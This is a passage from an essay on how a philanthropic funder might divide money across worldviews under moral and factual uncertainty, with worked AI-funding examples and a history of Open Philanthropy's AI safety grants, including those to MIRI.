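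One reader replied that this would change global health funding far more than Chappell suggested. A funder who wanted to build capacity might favour people with better prospects over the very poorest, and education or higher birth rates over saving infants. Chappell answered that lives are so much cheaper to save in poor countries that the difference in cost probably outweighs differences in what people can later contribute, and that saving infants is a very cheap way to build capacity. Another reader objected that many people fund global health because they think saving a life is valuable in itself, and that no bucket on Chappell's list reflects this.

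The second objection is more damaging, since a list of worldviews should include the reasons plausible donors actually have. But Chappell is right that distrust of speculative estimates is a better reason for conventional charity than indifference to animals or future people. Karnofsky had already named that distrust as one source of both the human-centred and near-termist views, and straightforward charity appealed to him for similar reasons. Chappell's list makes the disagreement about method central.

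His list also describes AI work more accurately. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a programme that removes one-thousandth of that risk has only a one-in-5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it is a long shot by either adviser's estimate. Coefficient Giving's version of Karnofsky's proposed approach now has four broad worldviews. They differ partly in their theories of change, the evidence they rely on and the timescales they consider, which makes them closer to the kind of list Chappell wanted.

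### Formal rules for sharing

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means rating each option by each theory, weighting each rating by one's credence in that theory, and choosing the option with the highest total. This requires a common scale for all the theories, which was missing in the comparison between chickens and humans. Several other rules don't require one.

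The simplest method divides money in proportion to credence. For example, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers the proposal that a donor undecided between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations give 60% of her earnings to health charities. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, adds a second stage. An imaginary agent for each theory receives resources in proportion to the donor's credence in that theory, and the agents then bargain over how to use them. Agents who care about different things can trade, so the final spending needn't match the original shares.

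*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates, again in proportion to credence. The delegates negotiate believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions, because a small group's favourite might win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so that the parliament doesn't choose something hardly anyone supports.

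Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. Following her favourite theory would mean ordering the pork pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They think her parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because it is the only dish that no delegate strongly opposes.

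A theory's number of delegates depends only on credence, so the theory can't gain power by implying that everything is at stake. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this approach can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of delegates rank three grants as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a funder who compares grants in pairs could keep switching between them. She can reduce the problem by giving the parliament all her decisions at once, but working out its decisions may then be impossibly complicated.

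Bargaining theory gives a more exact answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version of the solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. The funder picks the option that maximises:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i. According to that theory, uᵢ is how good the option is, and dᵢ is how good things would be if the bargaining failed. Changing a theory's units doesn't affect the result, so she needs no common scale. But she has to choose the point of disagreement herself, because the theories aren't really bargaining and nothing in the real world fixes it.

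This solution also depends on how many decisions she considers together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a woman is equally unsure between two theories. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing extinction. A different choice matters a great deal under each theory, and the other matters only slightly. If she applies the solution to each choice separately, she flips a coin for each, and the average score is zero under both theories. If she applies it to both together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters most under it, and the result scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both. A funder who uses this solution should therefore apply it to her whole budget rather than to one grant at a time.

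Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that, if returns don't diminish, the rule can recommend splitting a budget 60/40, but tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner is just as good under the rule. This is awkward because few people who want to split their giving would accept the coin. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness, with the theories' scales adjusted to have a similar spread. The 2024 journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the choice open.

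Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online tool for comparing such rules. The user scores each worldview on whom to value, how much weight to give future people, and how much risk to accept, among other things. For each project, she enters the chances of failing or doing harm and a scale, meaning the value the project would create if it succeeded and she cared about all its effects. Then she assigns delegates and picks a rule.

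The organisation tried a parliament based roughly on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two-thirds of whom were utilitarians. With the same delegates and projects, the recommendations changed with the decision rule. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining, approval voting and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview gets a share of the budget proportional to its credence, all spread the money across several causes. The tool is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but not for deciding which rule the funder should use.

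The rules ask for different information:

| Rule | What the funder has to supply |
|---|---|
| Maximising expected value | Credences, and stakes on a common scale |
| Proportional shares | Credences |
| Moral parliament | Credences, the options, each worldview's preferences among them, and a voting procedure |
| Nash bargaining | Credences, the strength of each worldview's preferences on its own scale, and a point of disagreement |
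| Rethink Priorities' tool | Detailed scores for worldviews and projects, the number of delegates, and one of the other rules |

All of them require credences, so none helps a funder who can't decide how far to believe each adviser.

### An invented case with three accounts of AI

The funder has $100 million for work on AI and takes three accounts of AI seriously. On the "fast and dangerous" account, AI soon surpasses people and may escape their control. On the "gradual" account, it causes serious problems over several decades, which institutions have time to address. On the "ordinary technology" account, it resembles earlier inventions and needs ordinary regulation. She has designed one programme for each, which helps only if that account is true. All the figures here are invented.

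| Account | Credence | Stakes: good done if the account is true | Credence × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| Gradual | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary technology | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

In the previous section's curve, returns grow as spending to the power 0.301, so she would maximise expected value by making each worldview's share proportional to (credence × stakes)^1.43. She could instead divide the money in proportion to credence alone, or use the same formula with each worldview's stakes capped at 5.

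| Rule | Fast and dangerous | Gradual | Ordinary technology | Fast account's share if its stakes are 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 82% | 17% | 1% | 99% |
| Shares by credence | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Stakes capped at 5 | 38% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

The Nash solution gives the same split as shares by credence if failing to agree would leave every programme with nothing. Multiplying a programme's stakes by ten then multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the best split stays the same. If failing to agree instead meant giving the whole budget to one account drawn at random, the split would be about 28/43/28, and the stakes would still make no difference.

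Maximising expected value is the right rule if the funder can trust her numbers. Dividing by credence loses about 14% of the expected good that this rule would achieve, and capping the stakes loses about 9%. Maximising expected value also does more for the less important accounts than their percentages suggest. If the gradual account is true, 17% of the budget does 59% as much good as the whole budget would. The rule's weakness is its sensitivity to the estimated stakes. When an adviser raises the stakes of the fast account from 20 to 200, the gradual programme's share drops from 17% to less than 1%, although nobody has learned anything new about gradual AI.

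How much this matters depends on how wrong the adviser might be. The next table assumes he claims 200 and shows how much expected good she would lose, compared with the best possible split, for three possible values of the true stakes.

| True stakes of the fast account | Loss from maximising on the claim of 200 | Loss from shares by credence | Loss from the cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 8% | 3% |
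| 20 | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| 200 | 0% | 28% | 23% |

If she believes a claim that is ten times too high, she loses only 6%, less than under either alternative. She loses heavily only if the claim is 100 times too high. The fact that people exaggerate is therefore not enough to justify a cautious rule. She would have to think that errors of a factor of 100 are a real possibility. For AI they may be, since the two advisers' credences already differ by more than that.

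Dividing the money by credence protects the funder completely against inflated stakes, but only because it ignores stakes. The ordinary technology programme would still get $30 million if it did a thousandth as much good. An adviser who can't gain by exaggerating the stakes may exaggerate the probability instead. The three accounts disagree about facts, so the funder can't justify the split as a fair deal between people with different values. Her best defence of it here is that she has no idea how large the stakes are, which is hard to believe when one account involves extinction and another involves ordinary regulation.

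The cap keeps some information about stakes, since the ordinary technology programme gets only 4%, and it prevents any claim about the fast account from dominating the budget. But it treats the fast and gradual accounts as equally important, so the fast account gets less only because it is less likely. The choice of 5 is also arbitrary, and a cap of 10 would make the split about 63/35/2. Whatever cap she starts with, the funder should raise it as the argument for high stakes becomes more robust. Otherwise she will repeat the mistake of the five-point scale, which couldn't register a larger universe.

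The example leaves out programmes that would help under more than one account, and these may be the best use of the money. Suppose that independent testing of AI systems would do 80% as much good as the true account's own programme, whichever account that is. If she spent the whole budget on testing, she would do 80% of the good she could have done had she known the true account in advance. The 30/40/30 split does 70% if the fast or ordinary account is true and 76% if the gradual one is. Delegates in a moral parliament would look for such compromises, while a funder who gave each account a separate bucket could easily miss them.

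The funder also has to decide how quickly to change the shares when her views change. Karnofsky favoured stable budgets and gradual adjustments over several years, especially for cuts, because staff and grantees need to plan. Suppose she divides $100 million a year in proportion to her credences, and new evidence raises her credence in the fast account from 0.3 to 0.5. If she phases in the change over four years, the programme based on that account gets $35 million, $40 million, $45 million and then $50 million. But if the fast account is true, the later increases may come too late. She could instead raise that programme's budget to $50 million immediately and cut the others gradually, which would take about $30 million from her savings over the first three years.

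## Is splitting by worldview incoherent?

Stable budgets help staff plan, but they also keep money in a cause in years when its remaining grants are poor and another cause's are excellent. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere argues that a funder who gives each cause a fixed sum every year contradicts herself about what the causes are worth and does less good of every kind than she could.

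He starts from what her choices imply. Suppose two grants cost the same, and she picks the one that does 3 units of good in cause R over the one that does 5 units in cause G. She is acting as if 3 units of R were worth more than 5 of G. If she also prefers 10 units of G to 2 units of R, then her implied exchange rate between the causes is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 units of R for each unit of G.

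Fixed budgets can make that rate swing from year to year. The figures below are invented.

| | What another $1 million buys in G | What another $1 million buys in R |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 units | 1 unit |
| Year 2 | 1 unit | 4 units |

If she leaves the budgets alone in year 1, she implies that a unit of R is worth at least 4 units of G. If she leaves them alone in year 2, she implies that a unit of G is worth at least 4 units of R. Both can't be true. She could instead move $1 million from R to G in year 1, and $1 million from G to R in year 2:

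- Change in G: 4 − 1 = 3 units more
- Change in R: 4 − 1 = 3 units more

Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. We can see that she should make it without knowing how a unit of G compares with a unit of R.

The loss from fixed budgets can still be fairly small. Suppose two causes each get $50 million a year, returns diminish along Karnofsky's curve, and the causes take turns being four times as good as the other. The best plan would give about 88% of each year's money to the cause that is better that year, and would do about 8% more good in both causes than the fixed budgets. If returns didn't diminish, the gain would be 60%.

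### Saving, lending and fixing a rate

Saving solves half of the problem. The manager of R's budget can hold back $1 million in year 1 and spend it in year 2, which gains 3 units of R. The manager of G's budget needs to do the opposite and spend some of year 2's money in year 1. A foundation with a large endowment can allow both, so neither manager has to make a deal with the other.

Under the plan that Open Philanthropy published in 2018, each bucket would hold capital, and its staff would decide whether a grant was good enough to make now or whether to save the money. Sempere quotes this passage as evidence of the inconsistency, because each bucket would have its own benchmark. But the freedom to save removes much of the flaw. The plan's preference for stable yearly budgets is stronger evidence for his charge. Even so, a foundation might reasonably accept a loss of 8% if reshuffling its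 budgets every year would drive away good staff and grantees. Sempere says that he has little insight into how Open Philanthropy works, and that more elaborate versions of worldview diversification can probably fix the problem.

The managers could also trade. If R's manager lends G's manager $1 million in year 1, any repayment between $250,000 and $4 million in year 2 leaves both better off. Sempere objects that the amount will depend on arbitrary things such as who is the tougher negotiator. The funder can avoid this by setting the terms herself, since all the money is hers. But she would still have to forecast year 2, and the forecast could be wrong. If R's opportunities got worse instead of better, its manager would regret the loan.

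With a fixed exchange rate, the funder needs no loans. If she counts one unit of G as equal to one unit of R, her last $1 million goes to G in year 1 and to R in year 2, and any rate between four to one and one to four gives the same result. At ten to one, it would go to the same cause in both years. For humans and hens, where plausible rates differ by a factor of thousands, a fixed rate could easily bring back the concentration she was trying to avoid. She can prevent this by choosing her shares first, finding the exchange rate that would produce them in a typical year, and then keeping to that rate as opportunities change. Her choices would be consistent, but the rate would come from her preferred shares rather than from an estimate of what the causes are worth.

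Sempere would rather she estimated the relative values directly and then equalised the value of the last dollar spent across causes and years. He concedes that nobody can yet do this well. He considers estimation fairly advanced in global health, nascent in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative longtermist work. He thinks a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could get better methods for less than $10 million. When he wrote this, he worked for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which was developing such estimates, so he had some stake in the recommendation. But $10 million is small compared with an 8% gain on a large budget.

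### Several values and no common scale

Some readers replied that one person can hold several value systems with no single correct exchange rate between them. One said that splitting the money was close to what they would do in their head if asked how much they valued each outcome. Sempere answered that people can estimate their values by reflection, much as they estimate probabilities.

The readers have a good answer to his recommendation but not to his example. Moving the money gains 3 units of each kind of good on any scale, so a funder who has no scale should still move it. Once she has made every such improvement, she will also act as if she had a scale. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that when a machine acts for two people with the same beliefs but different goals, a plan leaves no further gain for both of them only if it maximises a weighted sum of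 their goals, with weights fixed over time. The result doesn't determine the weights, so the funder can choose them by any of the methods in the previous section, as long as she doesn't let them drift for no reason.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The AI advisers share a goal and disagree about facts, so the funder can average their credences and do one calculation. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan left open whether to handle worldviews this way or as separate agents who make deals with each other. The funder needs a reason to choose separate agents for a factual dispute, because people with different beliefs will agree to deals that achieve nothing.

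Suppose she splits her $100 million into two equal buckets. The manager of the "early" bucket puts 90% on transformative AI arriving before 2030, and the manager of the "late" bucket puts 10% on it. They bet $40 million. The early manager expects to gain:

0.9 × $40 million − 0.1 × $40 million = $32 million

The late manager also thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, so he expects to gain $32 million too. Together they expect to gain $64 million, but the bet only moves money from one bucket to the other. If the funder averages their credences and gets 50%, she expects neither bucket to gain. At any other credence, she expects one bucket to lose what the other gains.

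The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, a poor country is deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it by bringing a flood of foreign goods and people. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it. It gives no reason to refuse either, since the organisation would have to decide for itself which group was right.

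The loan between G and R is different because both managers can agree on what the money will buy each year. Moving it produces 3 more units of each. If they agreed to the loan only because they had different forecasts for year 2, it would be partly a bet. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a "belief-proof" Pareto condition that separates the two cases by counting unanimous preferences only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. If the funder considers every credence from 10% to 90% reasonable, the $40 million bet fails, because no single credence in that range makes both managers expect to gain.

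Mongin also describes a theorem about a funder whose managers differ in both their probabilities and their values. If she wants to maximise expected value and endorse every preference they share, she generally has to adopt one manager's probabilities or one manager's values outright. On a stricter version of the requirement, this is impossible. On Mongin's reading, most writers on the theorem would keep the expected-value reasoning and drop the requirement to endorse every shared preference. A funder who averages her managers' credences does the same when she turns down their bet.

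He goes further and argues that people can agree spuriously even when they know exactly what will happen. If everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier, one group may want the first effect and tolerate the second, while another group does the reverse. This seems too strict, because both groups will get a result they prefer on balance and neither will discover that it was mistaken. The same is true of two worldviews that support one grant for different moral reasons, so the funder need not be suspicious of their agreement.

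### What the bet can still do

The bet creates no money but moves it to the manager who turns out to be right. Critch shows that two people with different beliefs cannot avoid such transfers if they want a plan that neither would wish to renegotiate. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot that gives their interests fixed weights can do as well for both. The robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot sees.

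This rule explains why someone might choose a stake of $40 million for the bet between the two AI buckets. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, equal starting weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. The bet would produce the same ratio, leaving the early bucket with $90 million and the late bucket with $10 million. A funder who began with 50% credence in each manager's view and divided her money by credence would reach the same split by updating her credences. So she doesn't need the managers to bet, though writing down the terms in advance would make it harder for her to explain away a result she disliked.

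Critch points out that the winner of such a bet gains credibility, and that the plan also gives more weight to the winner's goals. The added weight is harmless if the managers share a goal, but it would be strange if their goals differed, because a manager who predicts AI correctly has not shown that hens matter less than people.

The bet also pays the early manager too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, he collects $40 million after the event his programmes were supposed to prepare for. If the late manager wins, he has decades to spend his winnings. A better arrangement would move money to the early bucket before anyone knows who is right.

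Suppose each bucket has $40 million to spend before 2030 and $40 million to spend afterwards, and each programme helps only if its manager is right. The funder could let the early bucket spend $5 million of its later money before 2030, and have the late bucket spend $5 million of its earlier money afterwards. If returns in each period follow Karnofsky's curve, the early programme does 3.6% more good if AI arrives before 2030, and the late programme does less than 0.2% less good if it doesn't. Provided the two programmes are about equally valuable when they are needed, the swap is worth making even at the late manager's 10% credence that AI arrives before 2030. This is the same kind of loan as the one between G and R, and it produces a real gain because the two programmes need their money at different times.

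### When the funder can't settle on a credence

The case for a single calculation assumes that she can combine the advisers' credences sensibly, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose one adviser thinks a testing law has a 90% chance of passing and would do 1 unit of good, while another thinks it has a 10% chance of passing and would do 9 units. Both put its expected value at 0.9 units. If she averages the probabilities and the benefits separately, she gets a 50% chance of 5 units, or an expected value of 2.5 units, almost three times either adviser's estimate. She should average the advisers' expected values, or their whole scenarios, instead.

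Mongin gives an example in which averaging fails even for one question. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which, say, 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and then put it back. Each sees only their own ball and gives the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both say 5%, so the average is 5%. But an observer who knows how they reason can tell that both drew white balls, because anyone with a black ball would have said 95%, so the total is two, which is even. The problem disappears once the two people tell each other what they drew, and AI advisers who have argued for weeks have largely shared their evidence already.

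A more radical defence of splitting is that she shouldn't have a single credence. On this view, when the evidence is too poor to support one number, an honest person has an imprecise credence, such as "somewhere between 0.12% and 20%". An expected-value calculation then gives a range of answers, some favouring the AI research programme and some favouring bednets, so neither choice is clearly a mistake.

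Critics reply that people who force themselves to make a best guess will make better decisions. In a standard kind of example, the funder can accept either or both of two bets on whether transformative AI will arrive before 2030. One pays $15 if it doesn't and costs $10 if it does, and the other pays $15 if it does and costs $10 if it doesn't. If her credence spans the whole range from 10% to 90%, she may see no clear reason to accept either bet, but accepting both guarantees her $5. *The learning trap* traces versions of this practical criticism to Elga's 2010 work and reports two replies. The first is that any claim that one person's decisions turn out "better" assumes knowledge of which outcomes are better, which the uncertain person lacks. The second is that the arguments for precise credences come from settings with feedback, such as markets and repeated bets, whereas nobody will observe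 the full long-run consequences of a grant.

The point about feedback is fair, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. But it doesn't justify turning down both bets, because someone who does so can see in advance that she is giving up $5 whatever happens. The funder with fixed yearly budgets made the same mistake when she treated each year separately. Someone with imprecise credences can avoid it by looking at her decisions together, without inventing a precise probability.

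Imprecise credences don't justify a balanced split either. On the earlier figures, $100 million would save 25,000 lives through bednets, and either 9,600 or 1.6 million through the AI programme, depending on which adviser's credence the funder uses. If she wants the best worst case, she should give everything to bednets. If she wants to minimise her maximum regret, meaning the largest gap between what she achieves and what she could have achieved, she should give about 99% to AI. Both are recognised rules for people who can't assign probabilities, but neither supports a 50/50 split here, so if returns don't diminish, that split needs some other defence.

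Imprecise probabilities don't get rid of spurious agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when everyone starts from the same set of possible probabilities.

The advisers' views may be easier to combine than this defence implies. A reader of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* argued that most worldviews are "local", meaning that each gives strong predictions about only a few things. One adviser might have firm views on how fast AI will improve but vague ones on how governments will respond, and the other the reverse. The funder could then use each adviser's judgement where it is strongest. This won't help when both have firm, opposing views on the same question, as the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration did on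 timing.

### Fallible calculations

Richard Chappell, who proposed the alternative list of buckets in the previous section, defends splitting without relying on imprecise credences. He thinks that maximising expected choiceworthiness may suit an ideal agent but is too risky for people. It puts every decision through one calculation, so a single mistake about the stakes can misdirect all the money. If the funder instead divides the money among several imaginary agents, roughly in proportion to how credible their worldviews are, she wastes only a small share on a worldview that she should never have included. Some of these agents can also advocate for shrimp or future generations when conventional opinion ignores them. Chappell admits that any rule for setting the shares is somewhat arbitrary, and that he can't show the result is the best possible.

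His argument is relevant to AI because it applies to factual mistakes as well as moral ones. But it shows only that the funder should guard against a bad calculation. Separate agents are one way to do that, but she could instead cap the stakes or use a weight limit, and still compare all her AI grants by one standard. One of Chappell's readers also pointed out that maximising expected choiceworthiness already leads to some diversification when returns diminish, as it did in the invented case with three accounts of AI.

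It is also unclear whose portfolio should be balanced. Chappell wants society as a whole to support every credible worldview, and he accepts that a donor might help most by giving everything to a neglected cause. He has individuals in mind, but the reader noted that even Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025 was only about 0.001% of the world's output, so it is a small donor on that scale too. A large foundation that wanted to balance the world's spending might therefore have to concentrate its own on whatever everyone else neglects.

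### Which splits survive

Separate buckets are easiest to defend when they serve different values. The funder doesn't need a common scale for those values, but she should let each bucket save and borrow, and approve trades that benefit both buckets when judged by the same beliefs. Fixed yearly budgets are harder to justify, except as a convenience for staff, and she should revise them when the gap between causes becomes large.

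When advisers share a goal but disagree about AI, she should start with a single budget. She may well end up dividing it among several programmes, because returns diminish, because early and late work need money at different times, or because a small programme would teach her something. If she thinks the fast account of AI has a 30% chance of being true, she should use that probability when calculating how to spend the budget, but it doesn't entitle anyone who believes the account to 30% of the money.

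Disagreements about method are the hardest to fit into one budget, because an expected-value calculation built from arguments with several steps already relies on one adviser's method. The funder could reasonably set aside part of the AI budget for grants that an adviser who trusts only historical trends would choose, such as work on harms that AI systems have already caused. She should treat that share as insurance in case her own way of reasoning is wrong, and reduce it if the method she trusts more keeps producing better predictions on questions whose answers become known.

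## What the approach did to AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy had to divide its budget while these arguments were unresolved. Its grants show how much AI received alongside bednets, cage-free campaigns and prison reform, and how willing the organisation was to support views of AI that its own staff doubted.

### What the organisation spent

One early AI grant went to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, in August 2015. A machine-compiled record, Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, lists it as $1.2 million. The next year, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the case for prioritizing AI, arguing that people were doing much less work on the risks than they productively could.

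By 2017 AI grants had reached about $40 million, according to Karnofsky's review of that year. The amounts he lists for all causes, including GiveWell's charities, add up to about $230 million, so AI received about 17%. But $30 million of the AI money was a single three-year grant to OpenAI. Without it, AI's share would have been about 5%.

Later figures depend on what they include. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Stephen McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes his total of $336 million for 2017 to 2024. Berger's letter about 2025 gives a figure only for technical AI safety, which excludes policy work. The public grants database gives a much larger total for 2025, but only if it includes a general fund for catastrophic risks as well as the main AI fund.

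| Period | AI grants | What the figure counts | Share of all giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $40 million | Grants recommended that year, including all three years of OpenAI's | about 17% |
| 2017–2024 | $336 million | McAleese's count of AI safety grants | about 12% |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | McAleese's estimate for AI safety | roughly 10% |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only | under 16% |
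| 2025 | about $400 million | Public grants from the AI fund and the general catastrophic-risk fund | under 40% |

McAleese's figure for 2024 and the largest figure for 2025 count different things, so the sixfold difference between them does not measure a year's growth in AI funding. Berger's figures for technical work use a single definition, and they rose from $46 million to $157 million while the organisation's total giving rose by over 50%.

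### Would a single best guess have given AI more?

A funder of the same size could have spent almost six times as much on AI in 2017 if it had funded nothing else, or nothing at all if it had funded only global health. Whether splitting the money helped AI therefore depends on which cause would otherwise have received all of it, and the organisation's leaders disagreed about that. Berger, who then worked on global health and American policy, was sceptical of the AI work at first. If the organisation had ranked all its causes on one list, doubts like his would have counted against every AI grant. Because it gave several worldviews separate budgets, his colleagues could make AI grants without convincing him.

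AI risk also looked odd to outsiders. In 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* presented it as one of the "unexpected paths" taken by a funder of malaria prevention. So diversification probably gave the AI programme some protection. The evidence is limited, though, because Karnofsky was in charge, already saw AI as an outstanding cause, and might have funded it under any policy.

There is also some evidence that AI received less than it should have. In 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of all capital for longtermist work, but AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks had received only about 28% of the previous year's grants. The gap is partly due to capital including money saved for later. Karnofsky wrote in his review of 2018 that the organisation had decided to hold more in reserve until it was clearer about its priorities. He thought longtermist work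 was generally less "shovel-ready" than the alternatives. The organisation was therefore mostly saving the money it had not yet spent on longtermist work, and grants for hens and bednets took little that AI researchers could have used at once.

Critics can reasonably call this underspending. Suppose a funder invests $10 million at 5% a year in 2017 instead of spending it. By 2025 she has about $14.8 million, so waiting was a mistake if a dollar spent in 2017 would have done more than about one and a half times as much good as a dollar spent in 2025. Some early grants clearly did that much good. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and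 security. Berger chose this example because it succeeded, and he discloses that his wife now works there. The average early grant surely did less good per dollar, but it could have done much less and still beaten a 5% return.

The same charge fits 2024 better. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* explains that the organization had by then revised its priorities to do more about catastrophic risks. Yet Berger describes a slow start for the technical safety team, and a post from late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, argues that the field still had pressing gaps. According to the post, giving immediately was especially useful because new donors would probably fill most of those gaps within a couple of years.

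In 2025 the team published a detailed call for proposals, changed how it approved grants and more than tripled its spending. Berger says that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, which is probably part of the explanation. But if the call for proposals and faster approvals also contributed, the funder's own practices must have been part of what limited its spending before.

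### The 2016 guess about diminishing returns

In 2016 Karnofsky thought that AI work could use tens of millions of dollars a year well, but that much more would bring sharply diminishing returns. This guess affected budgets. When staff couldn't compare two causes, they often gave substantially to each "up to the point of major diminishing returns", according to a post on Coefficient Giving's website about whether to give now or later.

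Between 2017 and 2025, AI grants grew roughly tenfold on the broadest count. On the curve Karnofsky used, spending ten times as much cuts the value of the last dollar to a fifth. The last dollar of 2025 would therefore do as much good as the last dollar of 2017 only if work on AI had become five times as valuable at any given level of spending.

Berger says that in the early years the programme lacked talented people and a clear strategy, whereas by early 2025 the main shortages in technical safety were money and talent. Early grants had helped to train many of the people who could now use more money. Karnofsky's guess may therefore have been about right for 2016 but a poor guide to the next ten years, because it estimated how much money the field could absorb at the time, and the funder's own grants could change that amount.

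However, the larger budget doesn't prove that each dollar continued to achieve as much. A funder may spend more despite lower returns because it has more money or thinks time is short. Nobody has measured how much the $157 million reduced risk.

### Paying for research it doubted

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, is the best example of Open Philanthropy supporting work that its own staff doubted. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five of the recent results that MIRI considered its best, with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's highly theoretical research agenda.

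The reviewers were not impressed. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had correctly predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. But MIRI expected this reaction whether or not it had made real progress, so the prediction gave Open Philanthropy little reason to revise its verdict.

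Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave something, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about it. MIRI also expected catastrophe with unusual confidence, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from having some people look for ways standard methods could fail. It also felt that MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review.

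The grant was an example of cluster thinking. The possibility that MIRI was right about something crucial justified some funding, but only $500,000 of the $3 million under discussion. Later grants were larger.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Renewal to be considered after a year | Staff judgement after the review |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | Staff judgement, aiming at about half of MIRI's budget |
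| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Two years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

The increase in 2017 followed one very positive review, by an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety. The review praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but now had a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made other AI grants in the meantime.

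One enthusiast can matter a lot if a funder averages reviewers' estimates. If four reviewers think a project is worth nothing and a fifth thinks it is worth ten ordinary grants, the median estimate is zero but the average is two ordinary grants. Open Philanthropy seems to have relied on something like the average. That is risky if a funder keeps asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic. If one in ten qualified reviewers would be very impressed by research of no lasting value, a funder who consulted 13 reviewers would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one who was impressed. This worry is weaker in MIRI's case because none of the outside academics had reviewed logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up when Open Philanthropy commissioned their reviews.

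Open Philanthropy relied on its committee for effective altruism support for the last two grants, and said that it saw the pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) reported that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant came to roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI now depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its money, although Open Philanthropy had doubted its main research. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had begun to give through Open Philanthropy, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

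### The OpenAI partnership

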